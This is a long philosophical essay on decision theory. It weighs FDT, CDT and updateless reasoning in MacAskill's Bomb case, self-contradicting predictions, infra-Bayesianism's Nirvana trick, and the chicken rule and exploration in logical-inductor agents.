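Rarity alone can't justify taking Left. Suppose there is no predictor, and a factory fault puts a visible bomb in one Left box out of a trillion trillion. An agent should still plan to take Right if she sees a bomb, because that plan saves her life in the rare case and costs her nothing in the others. In Bomb, the same plan causes the predictor to put a bomb in Left. The argument for Left depends on this link between the plan and the bomb, which the comparisons with planes and lotteries leave out.

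Bentham's Bulldog gives another case in which the prediction still depends on how the agent would choose, but the situation is no longer rare. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates each sleeper and wakes her only if he predicts that she would painfully cut off her own leg, for no benefit, thirty years after waking. He is right 99.9% of the time. Under FDT, she should cut off her leg when the time comes. Nearly everyone who wakes with this policy will have to carry it out, so FDT's defenders can't say that the situation hardly ever arises. They have to say that being awake is worth losing a leg, even though she is already awake when she has to cut it off.

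The case has the same structure as Parfit's Hitchhiker, in which many people think the passenger should pay once she reaches town. Achmiz would pay the driver because the driver gave him something valuable, whereas in Bomb he would get nothing in return for dying. But the sleeper has also received something valuable, so if it still seems absurd for her to cut off her leg, a sense of fair exchange can't be the whole explanation.

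### Whether the agent might be the simulation

Another defence is that the agent doesn't know what will happen if she takes Left. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) introduces this defence with a case in which Omega tosses a fair coin and puts someone to sleep in one of two identical rooms. When she wakes, she can take a box that holds $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. Taking it is worth $4,950 on average. Advice on what to do if the coin landed tails would be useless to her, because she can't tell whether it did.

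The essay argues that the agent in Bomb is in a similar position. The simulation has to see what she sees, or it wouldn't reliably predict her choice, so she can't tell whether she is the simulation. If she is, taking Left burns nobody and leaves the real Left box empty.

How much this helps depends on what she already expects to do. If she expects to take Left, the simulation sees a bomb in every game, but the real agent sees one only once in 10^24 games. She is therefore almost certainly the simulation, and taking Left will almost certainly save her real counterpart $100. If she expects to take Right, the simulation and the real agent both see a bomb in nearly every game, so the chance that she is real is about one half. Taking Left would then be about equally likely to save her counterpart $100 or kill her.

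Either way, she has good reason to do what she already expected to do. An updateless agent compares whole policies and prefers Left. But if an agent expects to take Right and judges the act by its effects, the possibility that she is in a simulation gives her no reason to switch to Left.

The defence also assumes that she cares about her counterpart. A reader of MacAskill's essay considered an agent who cares only about the individual she is now. If she is simulated, the simulation will end as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, Left kills her. She should therefore take Right. The reader explained that UDT can't represent this selfishness, because it assigns utility to whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me".

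Another reader objected that even this selfish agent would have wanted to commit to taking Left before she opened her eyes. The first reader replied that the agent had not made that commitment, and the two agreed that without it, taking Right would be rational for her.

Bentham's Bulldog makes the same point about self-interest and adds that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious. A conscious agent would then know that she is real. One could reply that any model accurate enough to predict a conscious person must be conscious too, but that is a large assumption for a decision theory to depend on.

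A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* avoided the issue of consciousness by changing the predictor's method. Suppose the predictor carefully analyses the agent's brain without ever running a simulation. FDT still recommends Left, because the forecast still depends on the agent's decision procedure, but the agent no longer has much reason to think she is simulated. So the chance of being in a simulation may make Left easier to accept in MacAskill's version, but it can't be FDT's basic reason for recommending Left. If the predictor had based the forecast only on the fact that people from the agent's country tend to take Right, the forecast wouldn't depend on the agent's decision procedure, and FDT would recommend Right.

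### A forecast that confirms itself

The remaining defence applies Soares's reasoning about the termite letter to the bomb. The predictor considers putting a bomb in Left and leaving a note saying that she predicted Right. An accurate predictor can do this only if the agent would still take Right after seeing the bomb and the note, since that makes the prediction correct. If the agent would take Left instead, she has to abandon the prediction and leave the box empty.

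This seems right as an account of the predictor's reasoning. But in the discussion of Heighn's essay, one participant went further and said that if the agent takes Left, the bomb she was looking at was never there. Achmiz asked what would physically happen. He imagined an agent who reaches for Right, as a perfect predictor foresaw, until an unpredictable cosmic ray strikes her brain and makes her grab Left. The bomb would surely go off, because moving her hand doesn't empty the box. The predictor would have left the box empty if she had been disposed to take Left, but it found no such disposition.

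Heighn accepts that the bomb can kill, but on his view an agent who takes Left dies in only one of a trillion trillion possible worlds. He also says that if we hold the bomb fixed and the forecast depends on her procedure, she will almost certainly take Right.

Suppose an agent is 99% confident that she would take Left and knows that she isn't simulated. Then she sees the bomb, which was nearly certain to appear if she would take Right and had a probability of 10^−24 if she would take Left. The odd consequence is that she should conclude that she was wrong about what she would do and is about to take Right.

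Demski argues in his comments on MacAskill's essay that any version of Bomb has one of two complications. If the predictor can fail, the description includes a prior probability of failure, and therefore also the cases in which the predictor succeeds. If the predictor can't fail, an agent who takes Left after reading the note does something logically impossible. As in *Coherent Care*, Demski judges agents by their average results over everything that the problem's set-up, or "construction", can produce, and Left is better by this standard.

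Demski adds that this result doesn't require FDT's disputed method of supposing that a procedure has a different output. If we treat Bomb as a one-player game, the strategy with the highest expected payoff includes taking Left. A CDT agent takes Right because she also requires each choice to be optimal when she reaches it, as Selten did.

MacAskill objected to judging choices by the prior. He imagined expecting to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tasting both and discovering the opposite. He thought the prior would still favour avocado. Demski correctly answers that the best policy by the prior is to eat whichever sandwich one turns out to like, so this standard also favours hummus. Judging by the prior and judging by updated beliefs favour different acts only when a response affects other cases, as it does in Bomb.

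Even so, an agent could accept Demski's construction and all its probabilities and still refuse to judge her choice by an average over cases she now knows didn't happen.

### What counts as doing better

Before MacAskill published Bomb, Schwarz had reached a similar impasse in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He wrote it to explain why Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, which he had refereed for a philosophy journal, didn't convince him. In one of his cases, an agent can escape ruin by paying $1 to a blackmailer who is extremely good at predicting who will pay. The agent will never be in such a situation again. FDT advises her to refuse, which Schwarz calls "insane" because she can no longer choose not to be blackmailed. But he admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

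He says that which theory does better depends on how we measure success. Among people who face the blackmailer's demand, those who follow CDT do better, but those who follow FDT may do better if we also count how often people face it. Similarly, among agents who see the bomb, those who take Right survive and those who take Left die. But among all the agents whose choices the predictor forecasts, those disposed to take Left are on average $100 richer.

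Schwarz suggests another way to build an agent who resists blackmail. An agent who follows CDT will refuse to pay if she has enough pride to prefer ruin to paying. This works less well in Bomb, where she would have to hate losing $100 more than burning to death.

Schwarz also describes someone who knows that having children would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might not exist, and he values even a miserable existence. FDT therefore recommends that he have children. Like the sleeper who cuts off her leg, he harms himself to secure something he already has, in this case his existence.

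Bentham's Bulldog says that one wrong answer refutes a theory of rational action, however rare the case. A defender of FDT can agree and still deny that Left is the wrong answer.

### Whether to believe the error rate

Achmiz said that if he faced the bomb, he would doubt what he had been told about the predictor before he doubted his own eyes. A failure rate of 10^−24 is hard to believe because a predictor who made a billion forecasts every second would need more than 30 million years to make 10^24 of them.

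It is also unclear what the figure measures. Another participant listed three possible readings:

- It is the average failure rate in a large sample of past forecasts.
- It is a theoretical average over some mix of types of agent.
- It is an upper limit on the failure rate in every possible case.

On the first two readings, we may learn very little from the figure about an agent who would take Left on seeing a bomb. The predictor could be wrong about every such agent and still be highly accurate on average if those agents were rare enough.

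The participant rejected the third reading because whenever an agent who would take Left sees the bomb, the predictor has certainly failed. This confuses her error rate in those cases with her error rate across all forecasts about such agents, which may be only one in a trillion trillion. The ex ante case for Left needs a limit on the second rate.

Suppose the agent would take Left. Before she sees the boxes, she thinks there is one chance in a billion that the true failure rate for agents like her is 1%, and that otherwise the stated rate is correct.

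| True failure rate | Prior | Chance that she sees a bomb | Product | Posterior after she sees one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−24 | Almost 1 | 10^−24 | 10^−24 | 10^−13 |
| 1% | 10^−9 | 10^−2 | 10^−11 | Almost 1 |

Once she sees the bomb, she should be almost certain that the stated rate is false, just as the woman with the tentacle should turn to hypotheses she had thought very unlikely. But Left is still the better policy when judged before she sees the bomb. Her overall chance of seeing one is about 10^−11, so a policy of taking Left has an expected cost of V × 10^−11, which is less than the $100 cost of taking Right for any V below about $10^13.

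Learning that the stated failure rate is false therefore doesn't change what an updateless agent does, because she allowed for this possibility when she chose her policy. It also makes no difference to someone who judges the act ex post, because the bomb would kill the agent whatever the failure rate was.

Larger doubts can reverse the ex ante result. If the agent gives the 1% rate one chance in a thousand, a policy of taking Left has an expected cost of V × 10^−5. She would then be indifferent between the policies if she valued her life at $10 million. Hoaxes have a similar effect. If for every 100,000 genuine predictors there were one sadist who can't predict anything and always puts a bomb in Left, the same agent would again be roughly indifferent. If sadists were any more common, she should plan to take Right.

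One participant said no evidence would persuade them of a 10^−24 failure rate, and that they would take Right while suspecting that it might explode too. An updateless agent with ordinary beliefs about predictors and sadists should also take Right. The theories disagree only about an agent who was extremely confident in the predictor beforehand. Readers may find such confidence hard to imagine, so their doubts about the story probably explain some of their horror at taking Left. But MacAskill is entitled to stipulate what the agent believes, and his objection still applies to an agent with those beliefs.

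### Acts, policies and commitments

MacAskill suggests that we can keep what is attractive about FDT by evaluating acts and dispositions separately, as some defenders of CDT do in Newcomb's problem. His "global" version of CDT judges each by its own expected utility, so taking Right can be the correct act in Bomb even if a disposition to take Left would have served the agent well. He denies that this makes anything both rational and irrational, because one verdict is about the act and the other is about the disposition. Bentham's Bulldog also separates rational acts from beneficial dispositions, and says that decision theory is about acts.

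In comments on MacAskill's essay, Demski points out that agents who follow CDT or EDT would often choose FDT over their own theory if they could choose a decision procedure for problems they will face later, while an agent who follows FDT would keep it.

A proposal from July 2026 uses this asymmetry to recast FDT as a theory of commitment. Everyone agrees that a person who could bind herself in advance to refuse blackmail should do so. Under the proposal, she should make one general commitment, as soon as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. She will then act as FDT recommends without having to claim that burning to death is rational or that her choice changes the past. Decision theory would study which choices are rational, and "commitment theory" would study when people should make their future selves choose irrationally.

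In the proposal's retelling of Bomb, the right-hand box holds a glitter bomb that would take hours to clean up. The agent weeps and reaches for that box, but she can't bring herself to betray her earlier self, so she takes the left-hand box and dies. The proposal acknowledges that it is an empirical question whether a real person could keep such a commitment.

A follower of CDT also has no reason to make the commitment cover forecasts made before she committed, a limit Soares conceded. According to the proposal, such forecasts don't matter because nobody has been predicting people accurately enough. That is fair for the proposal's readers, but the agent in Bomb does face an accurate past forecast.

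In the later essay where he proposed his calibration tests, Demski rejects the idea that theories of acts and theories of policies simply answer different questions. He regards an agent as a collection of decisions that share a purpose, much as an animal's organs do, so good advice should not make those decisions work against each other. But someone who followed MacAskill's suggestion might work hard to become a person who takes Left, then try to undo that work when facing the bomb.

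Demski offers one way to make this precise, though he thinks there may be others. An agent's decisions conflict if some other procedure would be better from the standpoint of every decision she makes. By this test, an agent who takes Right in Bomb need not be in conflict with herself. Beforehand, she would prefer a policy of taking Left. In front of the bomb, she prefers Right if she cares only about what happens to her now, so no policy is better from both standpoints. To show that she should take Left, Demski would also need to show that she should still care about the cases in which the box was empty, even when she sees the bomb.

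## Predictions that the agent can contradict

In Bomb, the predictor left a note saying that the agent would take Right, and an agent who reads it can prove it wrong by taking Left. Showing someone a prediction of her own choice causes difficulties even when neither option is dangerous.

Suppose a predictor shows an agent a card that reads either "left" or "right", and she then turns left or right. A card is *consistent* if she would turn in the direction written on it after seeing it. Her policy specifies a turn for each card, so she has four possible policies.

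| Policy | On reading "left" | On reading "right" | Consistent announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conform | Turns left | Turns right | Both |
| Defy | Turns right | Turns left | None |
| Always left | Turns left | Turns left | "Left" |
| Always right | Turns right | Turns right | "Right" |

If the agent conforms to the card, the predictor can truthfully show her either one, so he decides which way she turns. If she ignores the card, exactly one card is true, and he has to work out which. If she defies the card, whichever one he shows her will be false, even if he knows exactly how she would react to each.

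So a story in which an infallible predictor always shows his prediction to a defier contradicts itself. If he instead keeps the prediction sealed in an envelope until she has turned, he can be right every time, because she then has only one situation to respond to.

### What the predictor can do about a defier

The predictor can stay silent unless he has a card whose prediction will come true. An agent who defies every prediction then never sees a card. If she sees one anyway, at least one of her beliefs is wrong. She may not defy every prediction, or the predictor may be less careful than she thought. She may also be part of his calculation of how she would react to each card, in which case her defiance leads him to stay silent.

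He could also write on the card the probability that she will turn left. Tossing a coin to choose between the two definite predictions doesn't help, because both are false. Suppose she turns left if the probability on the card is below 50% and right if it is above. Any figure other than 50% is then wrong. If she tosses a fair coin on reading "50%", that figure is accurate, and she has no reason to be surprised when she sees it. If she turns right on reading "50%" too, no figure is accurate. An accurate figure always exists if her chance of turning left varies continuously with the figure on the card.

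Finally, the predictor can show her a card that is wrong. Like the agent who sees the bomb, a defier who sees a card should suspect that the predictor is less accurate than she had believed. She can still turn the other way without paradox.

### Rejecting the problem

In the dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Soares's correspondent argues that if problems with perfect predictors are contradictory, they can't arise, so it doesn't matter what a theory recommends in them. The correspondent's example is Death in Damascus. An agent can stay in Damascus or travel to Aleppo, and Death, who predicts her choice, will be waiting in whichever city she chooses.

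An agent who follows CDT treats Death's location as fixed. If she expects to stay in Damascus, she concludes that Death is there and prefers Aleppo. Once she expects to go to Aleppo, she prefers Damascus. She is therefore a defier of her own predictions. The correspondent points out that three things can't all be true: that Death is certain to find her, that she has correct beliefs about what she will do, and that she does what is best given those beliefs. Game theorists usually assume the second and third.

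Soares replies that this conflict depends on what CDT counts as "best". Under FDT, the agent recognises that Death will find her in either city, so she stays in Damascus and saves herself the journey. The prediction that she will stay is then consistent. Soares agrees that a program built to follow the simplest form of CDT would crash or loop forever. Joyce and Arntzenius developed versions of CDT in which the agent adjusts her beliefs until they settle, but Soares finds the result unsatisfactory.

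Researchers at MIRI have also studied programs that predict one another using a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that can give random answers about what the programs will do. They proved that stable predictions, which generalise the card that reads "50%", always exist in this setting. In ordinary games, these predictions match the Nash equilibria in which players may randomise.

The correspondent is right that no infallible predictor could always show his prediction to a defier. But the set-up is consistent for the other three policies in the table, so someone choosing a policy can't dismiss it. A defier who does see a card also still has to turn one way or the other.

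### Defiance as protection

Suppose the predictor shows a card only when its prediction will come true, and charges $50 to everyone who sees one. Conformers and people who ignore the card pay. Defiers never see a card, so they pay nothing. This is a simpler form of Soares's argument about the termite letter.

If the predictor instead gives $50 to everyone who sees a card, defiance costs the agent $50. Defiance helps only when seeing no card is better than seeing one. If he charges only for cards that read "right", she should turn left whichever card she sees. The only card he can then truthfully show her is "left", which is free. If she did whatever the card said, he could show her "right" and charge her.

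This protection is only as reliable as the predictor. If he mistakenly shows a defier a card once in a million games, her expected cost is a two-hundredth of a cent per game. When he does, she has to pay the $50 and can't get it back by turning the other way.

### The Nirvana trick

A third approach, used in infra-Bayesianism, keeps the contradictory cases in the model and assigns them a value. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, developed this theory of learning and choice. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a later introduction, describes it as a mathematical framework for studying artificial learning and intelligence.

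An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa want an agent to be able to use a partial description, such as "every second digit is 0", when the world is too complex for her to describe completely. In the simplest case, a hypothesis is therefore the *set* of all probability distributions that fit the description. The agent calculates each policy's expected utility under the distribution in the set that is worst for that policy, then chooses the policy for which this value is highest. Diffractor and Vanessa call whatever picks the worst distribution "Murphy". An agent with the hypothesis about digits will bet that the second digit is 0 but won't bet on the first, because she would lose under some distribution in the set.

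In this theory, an environment responds to what the agent does, but a predictor also responds to what she *would* do. Diffractor and Vanessa use the "Nirvana trick" to represent predictors. In Newcomb's problem it works like this:

1. Write a separate environment for each policy that the predictor might expect. In one, he expects the agent to take only the opaque box, so he has filled it. In the other, he expects her to take both boxes, so he has left it empty.
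2. Add a rule that if she ever contradicts the prediction built into an environment, she goes to Nirvana, an imaginary state with infinite reward.
3. Find the worst environment for each policy.
4. Choose the policy whose worst result is best.

| Policy | He expects one box | He expects both boxes | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

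An environment with a false prediction is never the worst case, because it leads to Nirvana, where the reward is infinite. The agent therefore values each policy at what it would earn from a perfect predictor, and takes only the opaque box. She doesn't expect to reach Nirvana, whose only purpose is to stop false predictions from affecting her choice.

The agent considers the worst case, but she doesn't give unlikely outcomes extra weight. Murphy chooses between distributions, and within each one the agent weighs outcomes by their probabilities. In Bomb, if the predictor checked what she would do on seeing the bomb, she would adopt a policy of taking Left, as a UDT agent would.

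Working programs can make this kind of choice. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports a test on Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. With these payoffs, an agent should leave the $1 if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time. The infra-Bayesian agents chose the best policy at each level of accuracy, but they used a world model designed for problems like Newcomb's, so the test doesn't show that they could discover on their own that they were being predicted.

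The version with infinite reward requires the agent's policy to specify a definite action in every situation. If her policy chose between one box and two at random with equal probability, she would have a 50% chance of contradicting either prediction, so both environments would have infinite expected reward. Diffractor and Vanessa instead let her use a randomising device in the environment, and treat the decision to use it as her action. They don't assume that the device is fair or that the predictor can't read it.

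The trick also can't make the contradictory story about the defier consistent. Suppose a modeller writes only two environments, one for each card, and sends the agent to Nirvana if she falsifies the card. A defier reaches Nirvana in both, so her worst result is infinite and defiance always looks best. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, a later post in the same series, rules out such models by requiring that, for every policy, at least one possibility avoids Nirvana. Without this condition, the agent would ignore everything else to pursue an infinite reward that never comes. The modeller still has to specify how the predictor responds to a defier, for example by staying silent.

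### Predictions the agent never gets to test

Suppose the modeller now writes an environment for each of the four policies, and the predictor stays silent in the one where he expects a defier. If the predictor charges $50 for every card, the Nirvana trick works, because a defier's worst result is silence, which costs her nothing, while a conformer's is a true card, which costs her $50.

If the predictor instead gives $50 with every card, a conformer should get $50. But in one environment he wrongly expects her to defy him, so he stays silent. She never sees a card, so she can't prove him wrong and go to Nirvana. This environment becomes her worst case and pays nothing. A defier also gets nothing, so the agent has no reason to conform.

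*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* identifies the problems that avoid this difficulty with a condition called **pseudocausality**. Let Θ(π) be the set of distributions over possible histories that a hypothesis allows for an agent with policy π. Leaving aside some terms that keep track of weights and utility, the condition is:

- If a distribution in Θ(π) gives probability zero to every history that policy π′ would not allow, it must also be in Θ(π′).

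Under this condition, changing a policy only in situations that have probability zero can't rule out a course of events. The $50 prize problem violates the condition. Silence is possible for a defier, and conformers and defiers act alike as long as the predictor is silent, so silence would have to be possible for a conformer too. In the story, however, a conformer always sees a card. The $50 charge problem violates the condition in the same way, but allowing silence for a conformer does no harm there because silence is better than a card and so never becomes the worst case.

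A problem is pseudocausal only if an agent whom the predictor has misjudged always has some chance of reaching a situation where she can prove him wrong. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* lists Counterfactual Mugging and the termite letter as examples. In the termite problem, if the predictor wrongly expects a homeowner to pay, he will send her the letter whenever her house is sound, and she can then refuse. Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor is not pseudocausal if he checks what the agent would do on seeing the large box full. If he wrongly expects her to take both boxes, he leaves the large one empty, so she can't prove him wrong. The Nirvana trick then ranks the policy that should earn the large prize no higher than always taking both.

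A small chance of error solves the problem. Suppose a predictor who expects defiance still shows a card with probability ε. A conformer who sees the card will fulfil its prediction, which contradicts the predictor's expectation and sends her to Nirvana. Even a tiny chance of infinite reward has infinite expected value, so this environment is no longer her worst case.

Infinite reward makes the mathematics awkward. Diffractor and Vanessa also propose a version in which Nirvana gives only the highest ordinary reward forever, which is more elegant but covers fewer problems. If Nirvana is worth N dollars and the predictor's error rate is ε, the environment in which he misjudges a conformer is worth εN to her. That environment stops being her worst case only if εN is more than the $50 she would get if he judged her correctly. With an error rate of one in a million, N must exceed $50 million. For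 any finite N, the trick fails when errors are too rare. It also fails when they are far enough in the future, because the agent discounts later rewards.

In the other repair, the modeller keeps the predictor perfect and gives some routes to Nirvana a probability written 0⁺, which works much like the infinitesimal probabilities that Lewis and Skyrms allowed. The agent then considers what she would do in a situation that will never occur. But the modeller has to add the 0⁺ by hand, since it doesn't follow from the probabilities of the observations.

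### An agent who is certain of her own action

An agent who follows EDT can't evaluate an action she is certain she won't take, because she would have to condition on an event of probability zero. If she is only nearly certain, she can evaluate it, but the result may depend mostly on strange ways she might come to take the action.

In the MIRI dialogue, Soares describes an agent who can take either $1 or $100. A cosmic ray has a tiny chance of striking her brain and making her do the opposite of what she would normally do. If she learns that this has happened, she will need a $1,000 hospital visit. She also "knows" that she will take the $100 if and only if a ray strikes her.

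Under EDT, she reasons that taking the $100 would mean she had been struck, leaving her $900 worse off. She therefore takes the $1, which makes what she was told true. Under CDT or FDT, she sees that her choice doesn't affect cosmic rays, so she takes the $100 and proves the statement false. Soares considers this an advantage, because nobody can make CDT or FDT agents choose badly just by telling them what they will do.

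Suppose someone instead tells the EDT agent that she will take the $1 if and only if a ray strikes her. Taking the $1 would leave her $999 worse off, so she takes the $100, and this statement comes true as well. She is a conformer with two consistent announcements, so whoever supplies her beliefs decides whether she gets $1 or $100.

A defender of EDT could say that she should never have been so sure of the first statement. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that a cosmic ray will make her take the $100. If she thinks the chance that she will take it deliberately is more than about nine in a billion, then the probability that a ray was the cause, given that she takes it, is below 10%, so she will take it. As with the tentacle, her decision depends on the ratio between two tiny probabilities.

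But certainty about one's own actions can be hard to avoid. *Embedded Agency* notes that standard Bayesian models assume an agent knows every logical consequence of what she knows. If she knows her own source code, she therefore knows what she will do.

Agents without this ability can run into the same trouble. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that chooses between $5 and $10. It gets its beliefs from a logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market where imaginary traders bet on them. Suppose one trader has most of the money and bets that taking the $10 would turn out worse than taking the $5. The agent believes this and takes the $5. Because the agent didn't take the $10, the bets about it are void, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same thing next time.

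### Two ways to keep every action possible

One remedy, known as the chicken rule, is for the agent to take any action it has proved it won't take. The rule is meant for agents that decide by searching for proofs about each action's consequences. If such an agent could prove that it won't take the $10, it could also prove "if I take the $10, I get nothing", because a conditional with a false "if" clause counts as true in logic. Under the rule, a proof that it won't take the $10 would make it take the $10, so if its axioms are true, no such proof exists and it can't dismiss the $10 in this way.

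The rule relies on the agent's proofs being sound. If a faulty axiom lets the agent prove that it will never launch a missile, it launches one. The agent also can't prove in advance that it will avoid a terrible action, even if it will. The rule doesn't apply to an agent that is only 99.9999% sure of what it will do, so it doesn't help in the cosmic-ray case. One reader of *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* points out that idealised agents with unlimited power to settle such questions don't need the rule.

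The other remedy is forced exploration, in which the agent takes each action at random with a small probability ε. The agent then sometimes takes the $10, so the trader starts losing money and the agent learns to take the $10 nearly every time. Exploration requires the agent to actually make mistakes, unlike Selten's trembling hand, where a theorist only imagines them.

Taking options at random, even rarely, can be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions. If each of a thousand decisions includes a ruinous option that the agent takes at random one time in a thousand, the agent has a 63% chance of ruining itself at least once.

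*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* treats a different problem as more serious. An action taken at random may have different consequences from the same action taken deliberately, because other people can't predict it as easily. Suppose the agent also gets $100 if a predictor expects it to take the $5. The predictor knows only what the agent knows, so he can't tell when the agent will explore. His prediction is therefore the same whichever action the agent takes when exploring, and the $10 always earns it $5 more. The agent learns to take the $10, the predictor learns to expect this, and the agent ends up with $10 when it could have had $105. For the same reason, the agent learns to defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who tries to imitate it. If the predictor could foresee when the agent would explore, random choices of the $5 would earn the $100 too.

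Assigning a value to contradictions can also go wrong when the agent applies it to single actions. Suppose she evaluates the $100 by giving the highest possible reward to every history in which she doesn't take it. If she has only one distribution, and it assigns a 99.9% probability to her taking the $1, the $100 gets almost the highest possible value and she takes it. If she were sure that she wouldn't take a ruinous action, she would take it for the same reason.

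She can avoid this by including a separate distribution for each action in her set. The value of the $100 then depends on the distribution in which she takes it. She should take the $1 if a ray nearly always strikes her in that distribution, and the $100 if rays are as rare there as elsewhere. In Soares's example, she has to know which of these is true, and she can't infer which from being told that she will take the $100 only if a ray strikes her.
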